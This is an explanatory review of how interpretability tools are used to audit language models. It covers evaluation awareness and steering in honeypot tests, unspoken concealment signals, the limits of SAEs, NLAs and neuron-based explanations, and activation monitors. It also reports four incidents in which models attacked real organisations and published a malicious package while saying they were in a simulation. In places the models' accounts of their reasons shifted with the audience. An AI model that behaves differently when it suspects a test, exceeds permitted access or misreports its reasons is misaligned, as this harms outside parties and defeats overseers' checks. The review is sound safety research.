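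Five models are too few to estimate error rates. An auditor who wrongly flagged 77% of clean models would still clear two out of two about 5% of the time (0.23²), and one who missed 63% of sabotaging models would catch three out of three about as often (0.37³). The audit also relied on the models' behaviour, so it provides no evidence about false alarms from internal tools.

Other false-alarm figures apply to narrower tasks. One of Anthropic's 2025 agents builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. But an auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't specify the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLA descriptions suggested that a model thought it was being tested during ordinary use. The descriptions suggested this in 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, both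 of which were about designing tests. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10,000 such conversations would have to investigate about 400 false alarms.

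## What have the tools shown about models that companies released?

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can score auditors on whether they find it. They can't do this when a company audits a model before release, because nobody knows in advance what, if anything, is wrong with it. Auditors can only check whether several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Anthropic has published audits of its own models that include evidence from the models' internals, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It believed this was the first audit of a frontier model to include such evidence.

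### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

One of Anthropic's tests used 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may expose this and that it could delete the files first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the scenarios. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of them.

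But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a perfect score may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic could have discarded the responses that mentioned a test and scored the rest, but that works only if the model mentions a test whenever it recognises one.

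The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a copy saved earlier in training. Several of the autoencoder directions whose activity had grown most on the misalignment tests were about fake or fictional content. Little had changed on ordinary documents. For the honeypots, the auditors measured activations only on the prompt, so the directions could not simply be reflecting the model's own remarks about a test.

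AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic thinks the model may have had this ability before most of the later training, which then made the recognition more prominent.

A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and researchers can combine the scores of an old and a new model:

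amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 3. The amplified model identified tests in its text more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often sooner. In one scenario it identified a test that Sonnet 4.5 did not mention. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 could have some awareness of a test without mentioning it.

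### What the 8% means

To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the auditors reran the tests while steering the model away from each of 14 directions that might represent the awareness. Ten directions came from the sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of short texts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

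| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Most directions produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of scenarios or in none, and the maximum was 8–9%. The highest of 14 results is partly luck. The original score is also imprecise, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still show no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). But the auditors also steered against ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder, at the same strength as the other ten autoencoder directions, and saw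 no misaligned actions. Chance, or simply disturbing the network, is therefore a poor explanation for the rise.

Because steering has side effects, it is doubtful that the 8% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour, which the tests had hidden. Steering too strongly makes any model incoherent. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error and left out garbled responses, but a fluent response can still come from a model whose reasoning is impaired. In the scenario about the students, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without any written reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic says this is unusual for misbehaviour in such scenarios. The steering might have led the model to take every action on offer without thinking about the ethics, or it might have made the model reason less well.

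A direction can also represent more than its label suggests. The one labelled "fake or suspicious content" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", so subtracting it could make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests. In another experiment, an automated auditor offered Sonnet 4.5 user data marked "Do Not Use" that would help it win a competition. Normally the model left the data alone. With this direction suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that doing so broke the rules. The model's good behaviour may have depended on spotting the test, or the steering may have weakened its concern about rules.

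Anthropic considers such a mixture of concepts less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out. The 8% figure could also be too low, because steering may have left some of the awareness in place.

A check without steering gave weaker results. The auditors took 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier copy of the model, because the final model gave too few responses that did not mention a test. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the directions predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Awareness of tests therefore seems to explain a small part of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

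The 8% is best read as evidence that the original 0% depended partly on the model recognising the tests, not as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. There is also decent evidence that the model had improved for other reasons. Even when steered, it misbehaved less often on the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did unsteered. On the research sabotage test, the rates were a few percent for steered Sonnet 4.5 and more than 40% for unsteered Sonnet 4. Directions associated with harmful AI personas had also become less active during training.

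Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators. It suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own, which fits this explanation. But the company called these experiments "far from airtight" and said it did not yet understand the mechanism.

### What later models left unsaid

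Sonnet 4.5 often said it suspected a test, so an auditor reading the transcripts would have known there was a problem. Such suspicion is harder to detect when a model doesn't mention it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in early 2026, descriptions from its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) suggested that the model took some situations to be tests without saying so. The auditors did not rely on these descriptions alone. Even an accurate description would not have shown whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior, which is what steering was meant to test in Sonnet 4.5.

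The findings for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, were more worrying. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment, interpretability tools regularly detected representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The model also occasionally worked out how a grader would score it without writing this down. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

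These findings show that the written reasoning was incomplete, but they are weaker evidence about intent. A representation of concealment might be active because the model intends to conceal something, or because it recognises that its action would count as concealment, just as a person can recognise fraud in a contract without planning to commit it. The auditors were examining actions that already broke the rules, so the tools added detail about faults that were visible in the model's behaviour.

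Evaluation awareness has become more common. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model also seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. But a model that can tell the difference can also behave differently in tests, so even a long series of good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

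### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 gave auditors a chance to study how models behaved outside a test, although the models had been told they were in one. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they attacked real organisations.

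In July, Anthropic's investigation of three incidents relied mainly on what the models had written. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described Claude as believing that the real systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions). By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

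In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. The main fault was bad judgement if the model believed this, but if it didn't, it was giving a false account of its own reasons.

Anthropic first tested the claim with experiments on the model's behaviour. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. So the model could classify the evidence correctly, but something about the situation had biased it.

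The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changing the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful action about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original route every time only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

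Its answers also depended on the stated audience. When researchers interrupted the replay to ask about real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. The effect is not large, but an honest report of a belief shouldn't change with the audience.

Two tools also provided evidence from inside the model. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The model had not written any such words. NLAs provided similar evidence. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions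 indicating that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text indicated this.

How much the 19% means depends on how often NLAs would give the same description for a model that sincerely and correctly believed it was in a simulation. If that rate were 2%, the 19% would suggest real doubt, but if it were 15%, the 19% would suggest very little. The comparison matters because more than two-thirds of the apparent doubt also appeared in the control (8.2%, against 11.6%).

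Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. For 103 of them, about 4%, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text. Anthropic called its internal evidence inconclusive by itself and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, which seems about right.

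### Motive in the other incidents

The second model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and later stopped attacking one company when it recognised that company as real. NLAs found a consistent sign of rationalisation at just one point in its original reasoning, after it had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise the internal tools found no evidence that it was hiding doubts.

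When researchers later asked this model whether it would go on if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but continued with the task anyway in 210 of those. NLAs showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signs of it in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. This difference could be due to chance, because if the second group was the remaining 15 answers, a signal that appears in 10 of 210 cases would be absent from all 15 about half the time ((200/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48).

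For Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary experiments gave a clearer answer than the internal tools did for either of the other models. The model identified the company it had reached as real, but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model still interacted with the company's systems in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only involved reading. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. So the model's behaviour depended on whether access appeared to be permitted rather than on whether the company appeared to be real.

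The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and has had only a preliminary assessment. The model tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but another configuration mistake prevented it from doing so.

Across the incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond the exercise or were trying to evade oversight. These conclusions rest mostly on reading transcripts, asking questions and replaying edited scenes. The internal evidence mainly addresses the narrower question of whether the models knew better, and it doesn't settle that question for Mythos 5.

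Anthropic says it still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Relying on written reasoning misled the company in July, but a less familiar tool with an unknown error rate isn't necessarily more reliable.

The company also could not find a single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from training but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks may not have directly encouraged it. More training aimed at alignment reduced it on a separate test. This finding is useful to a developer, and it came from comparing models trained in different ways, as sceptics of inspection would predict.

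### Would a monitor of the internals have helped?

Companies can also monitor a model while it is working. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the incident transcripts, the live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one.

Monitors that read activations are attractive because they don't have to rely on what the model says it is doing. Even a patchy signal can be useful. NLAs indicated that the environment was real at 44 points in the Mythos 5 transcript, and a single alarm might have been enough to bring in a person. But a monitor would have to run on a very large number of harmless sessions. If it gave a false alarm on 1% of actions, a harmless session of 234 actions would have about a 90% chance of setting it off at least once (1 −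 0.99²³⁴, treating the actions as independent). The incident assessment gives some reason to build such monitors but no evidence that they would be accurate enough to rely on.

### Did the findings change what Anthropic released?

The strongest practical result of these audits is that they partly corrected a behavioural test. Steering showed that Sonnet 4.5's perfect honeypot score overstated how well it behaved, but didn't provide a reliable score to replace it. The tools also found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness, which is a fault in the tests at least as much as in the model. They have been less useful for explaining causes. The mechanism behind Sonnet 4.5's awareness remained unknown, and the internal evidence about Mythos 5 only supported suspicions that other experiments had already raised.

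There is little sign that the findings have changed a release decision. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after the audit and chose the level of safeguards by testing for dangerous capabilities. For later models, the incidents changed the assessment of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites them in rating the risk from misalignment as low, no longer very low. Anthropic found those incidents by searching transcripts, and admits that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

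It has since added tests based on the incidents, including an exercise with no permitted solution. In its replication of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 misbehaved about 30% of the time. But the newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. As with Sonnet 4.5, auditors can't easily tell how the models would behave if the harm were real.

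In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model under two names, with stronger safeguards on the Fable version. Its system card again has a section on the model's internals, and an evaluation of whether the model tries to protect its goals from training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment remained low, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for such ratings and then decides by "vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to see what finding would have changed the decision.

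Anthropic has not presented these audits as certificates of alignment. It said Sonnet 4.5 was very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released", while calling the science of alignment assessment "extremely nascent". It added that even a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in real use.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it built the models, chose which internal findings to pursue and decided what to publish. It has disclosed plenty that reflects badly on it, but readers can't judge what it might have missed. It has signed an agreement for METR, one of the groups that OpenAI later chose as outside assessors, to investigate the incidents independently. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial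 agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

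## How much of a model do the explanations cover, and are they true?

An audit that finds nothing wrong inside a model can mislead in two ways. The tool may misdescribe what it examines, or it may examine only part of the model. Checking a few of its descriptions against the model can expose the first fault but not the second.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Saliency maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, gave early evidence that a convincing explanation can be false. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers and drew the maps again. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same.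 These methods were mostly tracing edges, and their maps looked convincing because people expect a network to rely on an object's outline.

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations again in 2022, using classifiers that relied on a planted cue, such as a blurred background. The explanations did a poor job of revealing the cue to someone who didn't already know about it, especially when it was hard to see. Some attribution methods also pointed to a cue in models that did not use it, so an auditor could get both misses and false alarms from the same tool.

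Some methods are limited by their mathematics. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone. A typical applicant scores 0 and Ana, who earns more, scores 1. SHAP's credits must add up to the difference between the two scores, so income, the only input, gets a credit of 1. The credit is the same whether the score keeps rising beyond Ana's income or peaks there and then falls. Ana therefore can't use it to tell whether a pay rise would help, though running the model with a slightly higher income would show this.

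*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for methods whose credits add up in this way and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. SHAP has both properties. For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like Ana's. The theorem doesn't cover probes, sparse autoencoders or text descriptions of activations, so those need separate tests.

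### Invented detail

The descriptions that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce clearly depend on the model, since a second network can rebuild much of an activation from them. But they mix true statements with invented ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the original text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified the subject as a person's real name but gave the wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

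Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions from their own NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were true by having another Claude model split them into claims and check each claim against the text the NLA was describing. About 64% of claims about the theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, when describing a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

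The same tests suggested two ways to tell true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, although the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for repeated themes and then check them with another tool.

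Researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An auditor who took every mention of deception literally would have reported that the model was being deceptive.

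Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model counted a claim in an NLA's description as unsupported if the original text neither stated nor implied it. Other judges saw only the description and tried to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, or to pick its true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuations |
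|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Descriptions can be mostly wrong and still be this useful. Someone who reads that a text reveals a singer's real name can pick the right continuation even if the description gives the wrong name. The network that rebuilds the activation can also use false sentences, as long as they vary with the activation in a regular way.

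The earlier experiment with deliberately false summaries shows that an NLA's explanations can be largely untrue and still allow good reconstruction of the activations. The NLA that started from those summaries ended up explaining 68% of the variance in the activations, even though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. An NLA that started normally explained 70%, but only 7.6% of its claims were plausible by the end of training, down from 21% at the start. Both quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the variance they explained. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary that concerned the last word still explained 67%.

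More training may make the descriptions worse. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't prove that one causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their own models. Neither group found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful.

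Part of the fault may lie in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly narrows this to "left or right". The average of left and right is zero, which is also the average of all four directions. A network that has to guess a single activation therefore gains nothing from the description, and the NLA gets no reward for it. With activations of length 1, the smallest possible average error is

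2 − 2 × (length of the average activation)

which is 2 in both cases. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the second network also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the words "left or right" now help. Their version kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards predicting activations, though, so a false statement that helps with this can still earn a reward.

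### Claims about what the model thinks

These tests compare descriptions with the text the model was reading. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model was thinking, which the text may not show. If an NLA describes a model as suspecting it is being tested, and nothing in the text supports this, the description may reflect an unspoken thought or be false. These tests would count it as unsupported either way, so the 76–93% in the table is not a false-alarm rate for claims about thoughts.

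The developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, checked the readings indirectly by rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary use, which should make Opus 4.6 less suspicious. The share of transcripts in which the NLA indicated suspicion fell or stayed level for all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from suspicion also moved the NLA's readings in the expected direction. This is decent evidence that the readings reflect something real. It supports comparisons such as "the model is more suspicious here than there", but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model is suspicious 20% of the time.

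A description may also reflect the network that writes it. That network starts as a copy of the model under study, so it can produce a plausible account of what such a model would think. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments in which the explanations drew on the describing network's own processing rather than the monitored model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their natural language autoencoder could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a claim back to the part of the activation that produced it. A linear probe is much less able to add information of its own because it only computes a weighted sum.

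Activation oracles don't indicate when they are unsure. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate the oracles' confidence, using models trained to hold a secret word. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracles score each one made all four more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method did. But an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such list.

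### What the dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly. Researchers can measure how much this error matters by replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones and checking how much worse the model gets at predicting the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer, with the best SAEs of the time, usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, which could worsen the predictions further.

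The rule of thumb that Filan used in his debate with Shah, in which a model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 as the training cost C rises, gives a sense of the scale:

0.1^−0.05 ≈ 1.12  and  0.01^−0.05 ≈ 1.26

If an SAE raises a model's prediction error by 12%, the model performs as if it had been trained with a tenth of the computing power. With a 26% rise, it performs as if trained with a hundredth. Bushnaq complained that most papers reported the damage on a scale that hid this. Neel Nanda replied that converting error into computing power is hard to do properly, because it depends on finding the right curve relating the two for each model. These fractions are therefore rough, and SAEs have changed since 2024.

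In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that the error in SAEs showed "no signs of going away". The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mostly by the size of the error and the number of directions in use, but later decided that these scores had taught it little. An SAE with no error would be wonderful, but nobody could say what an auditor could conclude from a smaller, nonzero error.

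Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and the results were mostly disappointing. A classifier built from a few readable SAE directions generally did not handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, although the team had expected it to. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly. Nanda and colleagues report that in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best direction for suppressing test awareness came from a single pair of prompts, not from the SAE.

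The same team still considers SAEs good for finding things that nobody thought to look for. SAEs revealed, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. This makes SAEs useful to an auditor, but they can still miss a great deal.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An auditor can show that a model has a deceptive mechanism by finding one, but showing that it has none requires accounting for everything in the model. In 2025 some researchers hoped eventually to explain 99.9% of a model, which would leave too little unexplained to contain a flaw. Others pointed out that the best explanations so far covered only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they set out to explain.

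The earlier formula shows what such figures could mean for an audit. Suppose a flaw sits in a single component, is equally likely to be in any component, and would be obvious to anyone who understood that component. An auditor who understands half of the model then has a miss rate of 50%. If training produces an aligned model 80% of the time and the check passes 95% of aligned models, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 80% to 88%. If the auditor understands only a fifth of the model, a pass raises the chance to 83%. If the auditor understands 99.9% of it, a pass raises the chance to 99.97%.

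Partial coverage is much more likely to catch a flaw that is spread across many components. If a flaw involves ten components and understanding any one of them would reveal it, an auditor who understands 30% of the model has only about a 3% chance of missing it (0.7¹⁰). This supports Greenblatt's point that you don't need to understand everything to catch a lie.

Both calculations assume that the gaps in the auditor's knowledge are random, which is probably too optimistic. Components that represent familiar things are the easiest to explain, and a harmful mechanism may not represent anything familiar. Its components may also look harmless when examined one at a time. Rising coverage is good news, but nobody knows how to convert it into a miss rate.

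Tools that describe activations in words can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation oracle can fail to report a concept even when a simple probe can detect it in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger, in which case a describer copied from that model might never mention it.

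The researchers also found that the NLA can miss suspicion a model has openly stated. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, and Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers applied the NLA to 50 random words of each response, and it indicated suspicion less often than the model had expressed it. Sampling explains part of the gap, because the remark was a small part of a long response. But even descriptions of activations right beside the remark didn't mention suspicion. The researchers could detect this miss because the model had written the thought down. If a model doesn't write down its suspicion, they can't tell such a miss from a correct finding that it has none.

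An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it describes, so it is hard to avoid describing only a sample of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. With the same effort, an auditor could cover about 5% of a 200,000-token transcript, at only one layer.

### Two laboratories change course

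Google DeepMind's team had once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but by December 2025 it regarded even a nearly complete account as far out of reach. One reason was the error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Another was self-repair, in which other parts of a network often compensate when researchers switch one part off, making it unclear what that part did. Models had also begun to use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which gave researchers far more to explain than one pass through the network.

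Nanda and colleagues decided to work on problems that matter for safety now and to try the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's reasoning or fitting a probe. They measure progress by tasks with a clear result, like finding a planted goal. They think ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, and want people to judge it by its results on such tasks.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made the change partly because a complete account had proved difficult, and partly out of urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better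 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning reveals less, developers have more need of other ways to see what a model is doing. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

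A reasonable worry about this approach is that if researchers judge interpretability only by whether it improves some safety measure, it has to compete with methods that avoid the effort of looking inside a model. Researchers will then keep whatever work beats those methods, and that work may not explain anything. NLAs are an awkward case because they help auditors without showing how the model computes its answers, and they may describe thoughts it never had.

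Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the task itself can test understanding. For example, if you think you know why a model deceives, you should be able to predict the smallest change to its prompt that would make it stop. This seems right, and it would expose a good many false explanations. It helps less with coverage, because correct predictions about one behaviour are little evidence about mechanisms you haven't noticed. The change of course looks sensible for a developer who wants to catch faults, but it means that two leading teams no longer have as their main goal the understanding needed to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism.

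### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had given up on a complete account for a bad reason. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, but Cammarata blamed weak tools and design problems in early networks. He retrained an old image classifier with ordinary improvements to its design, on the same data and at the same size. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

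Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. Many jobs that look unrelated grew out of each other. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity you count and what you accept as one thing.

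If he is right, the gain in coverage could be large. An SAE approximates a layer and leaves an error. Neurons are the layer's own parts, and (apart from a constant in some models) their contributions add up to its output exactly:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Each a is a neuron's activation, and each w is the fixed direction that neuron adds. There is no error term that could contain an unnoticed flaw, but the attention heads still need a separate explanation.

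Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and replaced it with activity predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the reversible damage.

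These results are impressive and much better than those of 2023, when one OpenAI project judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But by the same rule of thumb as before, 2.9% corresponds to a model trained with about 56% of the computing power (1.029^−20). Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description as broad as "American geography" would distinguish a Colorado neuron's passages from most other writing.

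inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and kept the same limit of 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If an auditor failed to understand 3% of those neurons, which is in the middle of Cammarata's range for Qwen, about 8,600 would remain unexplained for every token. The model that Goodfire tested also has a shared expert that is always on and that Goodfire had left untouched. Counting it, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%.

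Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, found more support for Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron was readable, but the standard automated description, which covers when it activates, doesn't mention "John".

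In their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons for safety work. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did. The researchers also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, whereas inspecting their internals indicated that it was still there.

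Even when neurons are readable, researchers have to choose which texts to read them on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but argued that its conclusions depend on the documents used. People want interpretability to warn them about behaviour in new situations, and an explanation that fits familiar text may not do that. The blogger asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn within a single prompt, and strange tokens known to make models misbehave. The blogger also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

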